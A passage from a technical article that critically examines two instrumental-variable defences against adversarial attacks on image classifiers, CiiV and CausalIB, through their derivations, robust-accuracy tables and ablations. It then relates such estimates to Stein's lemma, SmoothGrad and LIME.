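### Do causal effects grow with coverage?

Tang and colleagues justify the assumed response by observing that people recognise an object more easily as it moves from the corner of the eye to the centre and they take in more of its outline. This only suggests that the response rises with the visible share of the object, not that it rises in proportion. A network that can identify a car from one wheel, for example, gains little from the rest. Coverage also measures the visible share of the whole picture rather than of the object. If a bird sits in the top left corner, a mask centred on the bird and one centred on the opposite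 corner have the same coverage, but the second hides more of the bird.

A deeper problem with the assumption about confounding patterns is that the derivation requires K to be the same for all masks. The paper describes these patterns as local details that a given mask either captures or misses, so K would change from mask to mask. If two masks have equal coverage α and only one of them captures the pattern, the loss is α · |K| rather than zero. This helps CiiV in practice, because the loss then discourages reliance on the pattern. However, it also discourages reliance on any other small detail that a mask can hide, including those that identify the object, such as the shape of a bird's bill.

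Conversely, the method will mistake a confounding pattern for a causal one if the pattern is spread evenly over the picture. The visible amount of grass in a photo of a meadow grows roughly in proportion to coverage, which is how a causal feature should behave according to the derivation. The same applies to the coloured blocks in the toy dataset if there are many of them. The network's success on that dataset therefore doesn't follow from the derivation.

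Tang and colleagues accept part of this limitation. In an appendix, they restrict C to fragile patterns and exclude meaningful ones, such as the keyboard that usually accompanies a monitor. They consider this harmless because an attacker who may only make imperceptible changes can't add or remove a keyboard. By the same reasoning, CiiV isn't designed to stop a classifier from relying on the field around a cow, although it is meant to handle faint changes to the texture of the grass.

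The masks meet the independence condition for an instrument because the program chooses them without regard to what the picture shows. The exclusion condition is more doubtful. In the graph, R changes X and not C, but C is a pattern in the picture, so a mask can hide it. If the treatment is the set of causal features, the mask then also affects the output through C. Tang and colleagues reply that fragile patterns have no stable effect across masks, but this assumes much of what the method is meant to achieve. If the treatment is the whole picture, exclusion holds for the network's output, but there is no confounding to remove. If Y is the true label, the masks have no effect on it.

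### Robust accuracy

A method can work even if its derivation is flawed. The main experiments used three datasets of 60,000 photos each: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 32 by 32 pixel photos in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes and was scaled to 64 by 64 pixels. The network was ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design. The table shows the accuracy on unaltered pictures and then the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

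| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.42 / 0 | 74.53 / 0 | 71.17 / 0 |
| with random noise | 83.44 / 40.10 | 54.63 / 18.50 | 52.15 / 6.93 |
| CiiV | 86.89 / 43.23 | 58.88 / 23.05 | 49.18 / 8.73 |
| adversarial (PGD) | 83.94 / 43.18 | 56.48 / 20.04 | 49.79 / 13.52 |
| CiiV and adversarial (PGD) | 81.35 / 54.21 | 51.73 / 32.01 | 42.85 / 19.30 |

On CIFAR-10, CiiV matches adversarial training and is more accurate on unaltered pictures. However, it beats training with random noise by only about 3 points, while training with noise beats ordinary training by 40. With two other network designs, CiiV's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.98% and 38.24%. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) later re-tested the method on more networks.

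The results on mini-ImageNet are weaker. CiiV's robust accuracy is 8.73%, well below the 13.52% of adversarial training, and its 9.02% under PGD is below the 13.25% of random noise. Combining CiiV with RandAugment, a standard set of random image edits, raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 18.87%. RandAugment isn't a defence on its own, so the two seem to complement each other.

### Masks, loss or randomness

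To see what the loss adds, Tang and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-100 with the masked pictures but without the loss. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.32%, almost the same as with random noise. Adding the loss raised this to 23.05% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 61.88% to 58.88%. Training without the loss, which is the part of CiiV that the causal argument is about, therefore gives about four-fifths of CiiV's robust accuracy.

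Even the remaining 4.7 points don't show that the causal argument is right, because the coverages are nearly equal and a plain penalty on |Fᵢ − Fⱼ| would probably have achieved much the same. Keeping the loss but setting every α in it to 1 would test this, as would using masks with very different coverages. The published variations don't settle it. Random centres gave 22.90% instead of 23.05%, and two masks instead of nine gave 21.03%. Increasing the weight of the loss tenfold gave 25.02%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by another 3.6 points.

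The shape of the masks seems to matter little. Tang and colleagues tried two other formulas for g on CIFAR-10, including g(z) = 5/√z. This stays above 0.9 up to a distance of about 31 pixels, so the masks remove almost nothing from a 32 by 32 pixel image. Robust accuracy was still 41.05%, about 2 points below the standard version. Unless the formula is misprinted, CiiV works nearly as well with almost no masking.

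The random brightness offsets have a much larger effect. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.25% with one offset per picture, 43.23% with an average over three, and 37.87% with an average over five, which makes the result less random. Tang and colleagues chose three as a compromise because a single offset reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 82.44%.

Randomness can make a network more robust, but it can also make an attack less effective without making the network more robust. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, studied a network that applies random blurs, colour shifts and other changes to each picture before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 61.13% under AutoAttack but 29.91% under an attack they designed for random defences. One reason is that AutoAttack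 usually stops altering a picture as soon as the network misclassifies it, even though a random network may classify the same picture correctly on the next draw. A better attack looks for a change that works on average over many draws.

In CiiV, the masks and offsets are part of the network, so they presumably vary during the attack as well. The 43.23% may therefore be too high, though Sitawarin and colleagues tested a different defence, so the size of their correction doesn't apply to CiiV. CiiV's loss of accuracy also looks suspiciously small when the limit applies to the overall length of the change rather than to each pixel. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by 4 points, from 86.89% to 82.48%, compared with 28 points for the adversarially trained network. Some of that gap is expected, because the adversarially trained network was trained with only the per-pixel limit.

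Tang and colleagues checked for several known flaws in robustness tests. PGD reduced accuracy to zero when it could change the image without limit, and running it for more than 100 steps made little difference. Attacks that don't use gradients were much weaker than those that do, as expected if the gradients are informative. These checks make a completely broken evaluation unlikely, but they don't measure how much the randomness hinders AutoAttack.

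A more direct test is to switch the randomness off while computing the attack. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) did this in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, using a network whose first stage imitates the brain's visual cortex, including its random fluctuations. Much of the robustness remained, so they concluded that training with randomness had taught the later layers more robust features. If CiiV passed the same test, the case for its robustness would be much stronger, but the robustness might still come from the random offsets rather than the instrument.

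## Additive noise in a feature layer as the instrument

CiiV applies its masks to the input image. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) instead introduces CausalIB, which treats random noise in a feature layer of the network as the instrument. CausalIB estimates how strongly the output responds to the noise and penalises the network when different draws of the noise give different estimates. It builds on the information bottleneck, an older training method that already adds such noise for another reason.

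### The information bottleneck

A photograph contains far more information than its label. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, looks for a compressed code Z of the input X that keeps what helps to predict the label Y and drops the rest. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Training minimises

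−I(Z; Y) + α · I(Z; X),

where a larger α means more compression. For ten equally common digits, the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so an ideal code would need no more than that.

Mutual information is very hard to compute for pictures. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that a network can compute. In their method, known as VIB, the first part of the network computes a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each activation in a feature layer. The code is then

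z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε,

where ε is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A second part, the decoder, predicts the label from z.

Both bounds follow from the fact that the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is never negative. The true probability of a label given the code is unknown, and using the decoder's estimate q(y|z) instead can only lower the average log-probability. Therefore

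I(Z; Y) ≥ E[log q(y|z)] + H(Y),

where H(Y), the uncertainty about the label, is a constant. Raising this bound is the same as lowering the usual classification error. For the other term, Alemi and colleagues replace the distribution of codes over all pictures with a standard normal distribution, which can only make the result larger. The bound is the average KL divergence between each picture's code and the standard normal. For a single activation, this divergence is

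½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The compression term is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. Every picture then has the same distribution of codes, so the code carries no information. Minimizing the compression term therefore moves the signal μ towards 0 and the noise σ towards 1, while minimizing the classification error has the opposite effect. When Alemi and colleagues set α close to zero, the noise nearly vanished.

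This objective has no causal term, so if grass helps to predict "cow", keeping it raises I(Z; Y) like any other useful feature. The method can use a spurious feature even when a better one makes it redundant. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two input features. The first ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always gives the label. The second ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign is right 90% of the time. One bit, the sign of the first feature, would be enough, but a simple VIB classifier also used the second, for reasons Korshunova and colleagues could not explain. An attacker could therefore fool it by shifting the second feature by 1.

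### The graph and the slope

Hua and colleagues use the usual causal graph, R → X → Y with S → X and S → Y, where R is the noise, X the data, Y the prediction and S the "style" of the picture, which includes backgrounds, colours and camera angles. In their example, people ignore the grass when they recognise a dog, while a network learns both the dog and the grass. Treating style as the confounder is a bolder claim than that of Tang and colleagues, who restricted their confounder to fragile patterns that an attacker can change imperceptibly.

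Hua and colleagues argue that artificial noise fully meets the two conditions they list for an instrument, independence and exclusion. Tang and colleagues had rejected additive noise as too hard to interpret. Hua and colleagues add it to a feature layer instead of the pixels because they consider this level more suitable given how networks learn representations.

Their derivation uses the linear model from the first section, with S as the confounder:

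X = aR + bS + U

Y = βX + gS + V

Run the network twice on the same picture, once with noise r and once without. The outputs are

Yᵣ = β(ar + bS + U) + gS + V

Y₀ = β(bS + U) + gS + V

and their difference is aβr. Dividing by the noise gives the slope estimate

w(r) = (Yᵣ − Y₀) / r = aβ.

Style has dropped out. If the noise is simply added to X, then a = 1 and the estimate is β itself.

The estimate should be the same for every draw of the noise, so CausalIB penalises disagreement:

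L = Σ |w(rᵢ) − w(rⱼ)|, summed over pairs of draws.

The full training objective is the classification error plus α times the compression term plus λ times L.

Even in the linear model, w(r) equals aβ for every draw, so L is zero whatever the strength of the confounding, g. Lowering L therefore can't lower g. CiiV's loss at least contained the confounding term K.

### Is the noise an instrument?

At the fish market, stormy and calm days had different buyers, and the estimate relied on independence to average out these differences. CausalIB compares two runs on the same picture, so the style is identical in both and cancels whether or not the noise is independent of it. Even if pictures with grass were given large noise and all others small noise, the subtraction would still remove gS.

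The estimate is therefore a finite difference, the standard way to approximate a derivative on a computer. It is the change in a function's output divided by the small change in input that produced it. This correctly measures an effect on the output and does not require an instrument.

The noise can still serve as an instrument in the ordinary sense if the treatment is one noisy activation, the outcome is the network's output, and the data come from many pictures. The noise changes the activation. It reaches the output only through that activation if each activation gets its own independent noise, and it is independent of the picture's content if it is generated without using the picture. All the conditions then hold by construction, which is rare for instruments in economics. But this gains little, because anyone who can add noise to an activation can also set it directly.

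The argument does not hold with a different treatment or outcome. If the treatment is only the picture's content, exclusion fails because the noise also disturbs activations that encode style. If Y is the true label, the noise, like CiiV's masks, has no effect on it, so the ratio is zero for every feature.

As in CiiV, there is no arrow from the confounder S to the output Y, so the subtraction has no separate path to remove. The slope includes whatever use the network makes of grass.

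### Curvature and slope

A Taylor expansion shows what the penalty does in a nonlinear network. Let f be the output as a function of one activation h. Then

f(h + r) = f(h) + f′(h) · r + ½ f″(h) · r² + …

and dividing the change by r gives

w(r) = f′(h) + ½ f″(h) · r + …

When we subtract the estimates from two draws, the slope f′(h) cancels and

|w(r₁) − w(r₂)| ≈ ½ · |f″(h)| · |r₁ − r₂|.

The loss therefore penalizes curvature in f. For example, if f(h) = h² and h = 1, noise draws of 0.5 and −1 give estimates of 2.5 and 1, so the loss is 1.5. If f(h) = 3h, both estimates are 3 and the loss is zero.

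Suppose that one activation, A, represents the shape of the animal and another, G, represents grass, and that the score for "cow" is 2A + 5G. The slope is always 2 for noise on A and 5 for noise on G, so the loss is zero, although the network relies more on grass than on the animal's shape. If the score were A² + 5G instead, the loss would penalize only the shape activation.

The source of this curvature is also unclear. Alemi and colleagues used a linear decoder in their experiments with handwritten digits, and Hua and colleagues apply their method in the last layer. If CausalIB keeps the linear decoder and Y is the score before it is converted to probabilities, the loss is zero for every network and can't affect training. The loss did affect training, so the implementation must differ from this reading.

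If Y is a probability, it depends on the scores through a curve that is flat near 0 and 1, so a network could lower the loss just by becoming overconfident.

The other possibility involves the division by the noise. A feature layer has many activations, so the noise is a vector, and division by a vector is undefined. Hua and colleagues say only that they assume the magnitude of r to equal the intensity of the noise. This suggests that they divide by a single positive number, such as the noise's standard deviation σ. In that case, even a perfectly linear network incurs a penalty. If an activation has a true slope of 3, draws of +σ and −σ give estimates of 3 and −3, so the loss is 6.

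With normally distributed noise on all activations, the average loss for a pair of draws is about 1.13 · √(Σ vₖ²), where vₖ is the true slope for activation k. This is about 6.1 for both 2A + 5G and 5A + 2G. This version therefore discourages reliance on the animal's shape just as much as reliance on grass.

It would also largely repeat what the noise already does. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, worked out how adding noise to a network's layers changes the average training error. For the squared error ½(y − f)² and noise in one layer, the leading extra term is

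½ · σ² · Σ vₖ².

So training with noise penalises large slopes even if nobody adds a penalty. (In VIB, the network can evade this by shrinking its own noise, which the compression term discourages.)

### Noise that depends on the picture

In VIB, the network computes the spread σ(x) from the picture. If R is the scaled noise σ(x) · ε, pictures with grass may get more noise than pictures without it, and then R is not independent of S. This does little harm in the linear model, because the derivation of the instrumental-variable ratio requires only that R be uncorrelated with style. R meets this condition because the noise averages zero for every picture.

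If the slope differs between pictures, the ratio weights each picture's slope by σ², so it can differ from the average slope. Suppose half the pictures have a slope of 1 and σ = 1, and the other half have a slope of 3 and σ = 2. The average slope is 2, but the ratio is (1 · 1 + 4 · 3) / (1 + 4) = 2.6.

Using the unscaled ε as the instrument restores independence. But then a = σ(x), so w estimates σ(x) · β, and the network can lower its estimated slopes by shrinking the noise without changing how it uses any feature.

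### Robust accuracy

Hua and colleagues tested CausalIB on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (images of clothing in the same format), and CIFAR-10. They used a three-layer network for the first two and AlexNet, an early image classifier, for CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 50/255 on MNIST and FashionMNIST and by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps.

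| Training | MNIST, PGD-20 | FashionMNIST, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0 | 0 | 88.06 | 30.48 | 0.12 |
| VIB | 41.84 | 3.98 | 91.93 | 41.89 | 22.81 |
| CiiV | 48.48 | 15.01 | 89.50 | 52.95 | 33.62 |
| CausalIB | 53.71 | 14.06 | 91.76 | 54.11 | 35.89 |
| adversarial (PGD-20) | 69.84 | 41.87 | 85.39 | 65.91 | 61.20 |

CausalIB improves on the plain bottleneck by 10 to 13 points under PGD-20 and performs about as well as CiiV. Adversarial training performs much better than both, but it is less accurate on unaltered images.

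The 61.20% for adversarial training is surprisingly high. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports 45.8% for a much larger network under an attack with the same number of steps and the same limit. The attack on AlexNet may have been weaker than usual, in which case the other figures in that column are also too high.

Under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, CausalIB's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.70%, compared with 18.60% for VIB and 26.33% for CiiV. On CIFAR-100, with a 34-layer network, CausalIB reached 20.12%, VIB 8.49% and CiiV 18.34%. CausalIB's lead over CiiV on CIFAR-10 was smaller with larger networks, at 34.32% against 33.14% with the 34-layer network and 34.66% against 34.20% with a wider one. Tang and colleagues had reported 43.23% for CiiV with a smaller network of the same family. Hua and colleagues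 do not explain the difference, and they give no AutoAttack results for adversarial training.

CausalIB scored 95.10% under AutoAttack on MNIST, but the perturbation limit there was also 8/255, less than a sixth of the limit in the PGD test. Even the undefended network scored 56.01% under this attack.

All these experiments measure resistance to attacks. None tests whether the network now ignores style, the method's intended result, by changing a background, a colour or a camera angle. The closest evidence comes from attacked FashionMNIST pictures. Those made to fool CausalIB have clearer structural detail than those made to fool VIB, and Hua and colleagues infer that CausalIB learned more about structure. As with CiiV's toy dataset, the evidence consists of examples, with no count of how often the pattern appears.

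### With and without the causal term

Hua and colleagues also varied the two weights on MNIST:

| α (compression) | λ (causal term) | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.11 | 6.76 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 94.62 | 42.99 | 16.88 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 98.41 | 63.61 | 38.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 98.85 | 81.07 | 53.71 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 92.69 | 68.32 | 20.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 95.62 | 74.86 | 29.65 |

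At α = 0.05, adding the causal term to the bottleneck raises robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 38.98% to 53.71%. The causal term alone gives 16.88%, perhaps because nothing stops the network from shrinking its noise without the bottleneck.

The gain depends on α. The plain bottleneck works best at α = 0.01, where its accuracy under the twenty-step attack is 41.84%. Adding the causal term at that setting lowers this accuracy to 29.65%, and the three other values of λ that Hua and colleagues tried there give between 28.73% and 34.41%. Yet accuracy under the weaker, single-step FGSM attack rises from 66.06% to 74.86%. Since the causal term helps against one large step but hurts against twenty small ones, it may be making the attacker's gradients less useful without making the network harder to fool.

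Too large a λ also reduces robustness. With λ = 1, accuracy under PGD-20 falls to 20.49%, well below the result without the causal term. Hua and colleagues suggest that an excessive penalty interferes with learning the classification task, but accuracy on unaltered images is still 92.69%.

### Can lower curvature explain the gain?

No causal argument is needed to explain why penalising curvature can make a network more robust. To fool a classifier, an attacker has to raise its error past some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 above the current error and the error initially rises with a slope of 1. If the error is linear, the attacker has to change the image by a distance of 1, but if it curves upward with a second derivative of 2, a distance of 0.62 is enough.

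Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised this curvature directly, measuring it with respect to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, their 18-layer network reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with zero for ordinary training and 43.7% for adversarial training. A wider network reached 41.4%. These results are in the same range as CausalIB's, but the networks are too different for a close comparison.

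However, CausalIB probably doesn't work in the same way. If the error is nearly linear in the pixels, one large step raises it almost as much as many small ones, so FGSM and PGD should give similar results. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed this after further training an ordinary network on adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD with 20 steps, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% before. In the CIFAR-10 results of Hua and colleagues, the accuracy gap between the two attacks is 5 points for adversarial training, 19 for VIB and 18 for CausalIB. On MNIST, it is 24 points for VIB and 27 for CausalIB. CausalIB seems to have done little to make the network as a whole more linear, which is unsurprising because its penalty acts only in the last layer.

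Even perfect linearity would not be enough. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) proves that a change δ to the picture raises the error by at most

|δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ,

where ∇ℓ is the slope of the error with respect to the pixels and γ measures its departure from a straight line. Linearity removes only the second part. A network that relies linearly and heavily on a faint texture in the grass remains easy to attack.

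In practice, low curvature and small slopes tend to go together. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that penalising the slope and adversarial training each reduced the departure from linearity by a factor of roughly 100 on 10,000 photographs. So even a clear drop in curvature would not show whether CausalIB's penalty acts on curvature or on slope.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

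Some of the measured robustness may be an artifact of gradient obfuscation, in which a network's gradients no longer point attackers to the changes that would fool it, so attacks fail even though such changes exist. Korshunova and colleagues found signs of this in bottleneck networks. They attacked VIB networks on MNIST with 40 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 0.2, almost the same as the 50/255 in the CausalIB tests. As they increased the number of random restarts, robust accuracy fell to zero.

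On CIFAR-10, they tested a relative of VIB with a tighter bound. The best network kept only 15.8% accuracy under a combination of strong attacks, and results varied widely between training runs. They concluded that the bottleneck alone is not a strong defence and suggested combining it with a curvature penalty or adversarial training. CausalIB can be seen as a version of the combination with a curvature penalty, if its penalty acts on curvature at all.

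Hua and colleagues cite this study and offer four checks of their own. Two of them show that PGD-20 is more effective than FGSM. Another shows that accuracy falls to chance or below when the limit rises to 152/255. This supports CausalIB, because Korshunova and colleagues found VIB networks that stayed above chance at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture plain grey.

The remaining check is whether attacks without access to the network are weaker than attacks with access. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 is only 0.13 points higher without access (36.02% against 35.89%), which is well within the reported variation. For plain VIB under FGSM, accuracy is lower without access (39.40% against 41.89%), so the attacker did better without the network's own gradients.

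Hua and colleagues don't report the most relevant test, PGD with many restarts. AutoAttack is a partial substitute, and under it the gain over VIB on CIFAR-10 is still 10 points, down from 13. But on MNIST, where restarts broke VIB completely, they ran AutoAttack only with the much smaller limit, so we can't tell how much of the 53.71% would remain.

### The authors' own reservations, and later work

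Hua and colleagues list four shortcomings of CausalIB. First, the causal term further reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures in complex datasets. The drop is negligible on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy falls from 56.48% with VIB to 52.58%, compared with 70.10% for the undefended network. Second, they chose the weights by trial and error. Third, CausalIB is less robust than adversarial training, and they propose combining the two. Fourth, a linear causal model can't capture every situation because neural networks are highly nonlinear, so they hope to use a more complex causal graph in future. Even with a more complex graph, subtracting two outputs for the same picture would still give a finite difference.

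Three years later, most of the same researchers published a longer version, *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* (Yan, Hua and colleagues, 2025). It adds Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, and vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. The researchers also combined CausalIB with adversarial training and report that it improves robustness there too, which addresses one of the four reservations. They still use instrumental variables to separate robust from non-robust features.

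Other researchers have continued to improve bottleneck defences without an instrument. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) derives a tighter bound than VIB's and reports better robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses an already robust network to guide the training of another. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) uses two such networks as guides.

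The phrase "causal information bottleneck" also has several meanings. *CausalDiff*, a defence from 2024, uses it for a training objective that relies on a generative image model to separate the factors that cause the label from those that don't. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averages 86.39% over a range of attacks it was not trained on. In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2025) look for a compressed variable that preserves control over a target, so that intervening on the variable still has the desired effect.

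*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) discusses CausalIB and takes a different approach, using a causal graph that is at least partly known. In one simulation, a few variables cause the target, and many others only correlate with those causes. An ordinary bottleneck relied mainly on the correlated variables. When their relation to the causes reversed in new data, its typical error was 10.03, compared with 1.02 for a bottleneck given only the causes. The graph showed which variables to exclude, and adding noise to a feature layer does not provide that information.

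## What a linear estimate measures in a nonlinear network

The derivation of the instrumental-variable ratio, Cov(R, Y) / Cov(R, X), assumed linear relations. In a neural network, the effect of a feature depends on its current value and on the rest of the image, so there is no single β to estimate. The ratio instead measures a weighted average of the network's slopes, with weights that depend on the instrument.

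### Which slopes the instrument averages

*The Interpretation of Instrumental Variables Estimators in Simultaneous Equations Models* (Angrist, Graddy and Imbens, 2000) proves that the standard linear estimator identifies a weighted average of the derivative when the true relationship is nonlinear. *Empirical Decomposition of the IV-OLS Gap with Heterogeneous and Nonlinear Effects* (Ishimaru, 2021) gives a formula for the weights, and its simplest case can be derived in a few lines.

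Let Y = f(X) + C, where R is independent of the confounder C. Write 1[X ≥ x] for a variable that equals 1 when X is at least x and 0 otherwise. As X rises through its range, f picks up its slope at every level that X passes, so apart from a constant

f(X) = ∫ f′(x) · 1[X ≥ x] dx.

Taking the covariance of R with both sides of the equation for Y removes C, as in the linear case, and leaves

Cov(R, Y) = ∫ f′(x) · Cov(R, 1[X ≥ x]) dx.

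The same step with f(X) = X gives Cov(R, X) = ∫ Cov(R, 1[X ≥ x]) dx. The ratio is therefore

∫ f′(x) · w(x) dx, where w(x) = Cov(R, 1[X ≥ x]) / Cov(R, X),

and the weights w(x) add up to 1. A slope counts in proportion to how strongly the instrument pushes the treatment past that level. Ishimaru's example is a law that makes children stay in school longer. It may reveal what an extra year of secondary school does to earnings, but it gives no weight to university, which it doesn't affect. For the fish market, the working-paper version of the 2000 article, *Non-Parametric Demand Analysis with an Application to the Demand for Fish*, includes a graph of the weights and describes such estimates as "essentially local and context-specific".

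A gap between the ratio and the ordinary regression slope therefore doesn't prove confounding. Suppose f is a rectified linear unit, f(x) = max(0, x), and X is normally distributed around 0 with no confounder. Ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.5. An instrument that moves only values above zero gives 1, and one that moves only values well below zero gives 0. In three studies of schooling and earnings, Ishimaru found that differences in weights explained as much of the gap as confounding did.

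Some weights can also be negative. Suppose half the pictures are dark and half are bright, and an instrument brightens the dark ones by 2 units and darkens the bright ones by 1. The output rises by 1 per unit of brightness among dark pictures and by 3 among bright ones. On average, the instrument raises brightness by 0.5 and lowers the output by 0.5, so the ratio is −1, even though extra brightness raises the output for every picture.

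### Stein's lemma

The weights take a simple form when the instrument is normally distributed noise r, with mean 0 and variance σ², that someone adds to an input x. The treatment is x + r, so Cov(R, X) is σ². The bell curve φ of the noise has the slope φ′(r) = −(r/σ²) · φ(r), and integrating by parts gives

E[r · f(x + r)] = −σ² ∫ f(x + r) · φ′(r) dr = σ² ∫ f′(x + r) · φ(r) dr.

The boundary terms vanish because the bell curve falls towards zero much faster than any ordinary output grows. Dividing by σ² gives Stein's lemma:

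Cov(r, f(x + r)) / σ² = E[f′(x + r)].

The ratio equals the average slope over the noisy inputs, and the weights w are the bell curve of the noise. Other kinds of noise give other weights. For example, if a coin toss decides whether to add or subtract a, every slope between x − a and x + a has equal weight.

The lemma requires a continuous output whose slope exists almost everywhere, so it covers rectified linear units. The approximation of Chattopadhyay and colleagues failed for these units because they lack second derivatives. The lemma doesn't cover a classifier that returns only a label, because a label coded as 0 or 1 jumps at the decision boundary and has a slope of zero everywhere else. For an input on the boundary, the ratio is still about 0.4/σ, because the noise pushes the input across the jump.

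In an image, each pixel gets its own independent noise. The covariance between one pixel's noise and the output, divided by σ², is then the slope of the output with respect to that pixel, averaged over the noise in all the pixels.

### SmoothGrad and LIME

This average slope also appears in two popular methods for explaining classifiers. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) starts from maps that show the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel. These maps tend to be speckled, with apparently random pixels highlighted, so SmoothGrad adds noise to the picture, computes the map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. The averaged map estimates the right-hand side of Stein's lemma.

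LIME estimates the left-hand side. It makes altered copies of an input, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the outputs. The coefficients of this model serve as the explanation. With independent noise on each input feature, they equal the covariances divided by σ².

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a simplified version of LIME converge to the same explanation as the number of noisy copies of the input grows. The simplified version uses normally distributed noise and omits the original's grouping of input values into bins, its extra weight on nearby copies and its penalty for using many features. In the paper's experiments, about 100 copies were enough for close agreement, but the data had at most 15 features.

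With photographs, the covariance needs far more copies. Take a pair of copies, x + r and x − r, and estimate the gradient g (the list of all the slopes) from the difference between their outputs. For a quadratic function, *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* (2026) gives the covariance matrix of this estimate as

|g|² · I + g gᵀ,

where |g| is the length of the gradient and I the identity matrix. Summing the diagonal over d pixel values gives a total variance of (d + 1) · |g|². The typical error after averaging n pairs is therefore √((d + 1)/n) times the length of the gradient. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 150,000 pairs would still leave an error about as large as the gradient itself. SmoothGrad avoids this problem because each copy comes with the slopes for all pixels, and Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond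 50 copies.

Even so, the covariance is useful when the network's inner workings are secret. In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) multiply each noisy copy's output by its noise, average the products and divide by σ². This is the instrumental-variable ratio, although they derive it without a causal graph. They add noise to one random rectangle of the picture at a time, and prove that this lowers the variance for every pixel, provided that each pixel receives noise as often as before. They applied the method to GPT-Vision, a commercial model whose gradients outsiders can't compute.

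With full access to the network, as in training with CausalIB's penalty, standard software computes the gradient directly.

### Three features that an average slope misjudges

An average slope can be exactly right and still be a poor measure of whether a feature matters.

Let f(x) = x² and x = 0. The slope at 0 is zero, and with noise r added it is 2r, which averages zero, so the ratio is zero for every σ. Yet moving x to 1 or −1 raises the output by 1. Smilkov and colleagues describe a similar effect in photographs, where making a ball's pixels brighter may raise the score for "ball" if the ball is white on a dark background and lower it if the ball is dark on a bright one. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs. In a single ratio computed over many pictures, the two cases would cancel before anyone could take an absolute value.

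The second example is a logistic unit with weight 10, f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10x)), which rises from near 0 to near 1 within a short distance of x = 0. Its slope at 0 is 10/4 = 2.5. Under noise with a standard deviation of 1, most copies land on the flat parts of the curve, and the average slope is only about 0.39. The estimate changes with the noise as follows:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average slope around x = 0 | Average slope around x = 1 |
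|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 2.07 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All these numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The column for x = 1 also illustrates saturation, in which a feature has a strong effect overall but almost none locally. When a network already gives "cow" a probability near 1, the slope may be near zero even for the feature that raised the probability that high. At x = 1, the estimate detects the effect with noise of 1 but not with noise of 0.1.

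The third example is the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, whose average causal effect can also be zero, evaluated at (0, 0). The slope for each feature is the value of the other, so both slopes are zero here and average zero under independent noise. Raising either feature alone has no effect, but raising both to 1 changes the output by 1. A unit that responds only when an animal has both horns and an udder would behave roughly like this. At (1, 1), the linear estimate is too large. Each slope is 1, so the estimated drop in output from removing both features is 2, but the actual drop is 1.

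The same noisy outputs contain the missing information. *Hessian Estimation via Stein's Identity in Black-Box Problems* (2021) uses a second-order version of the lemma, which for independent noise reads

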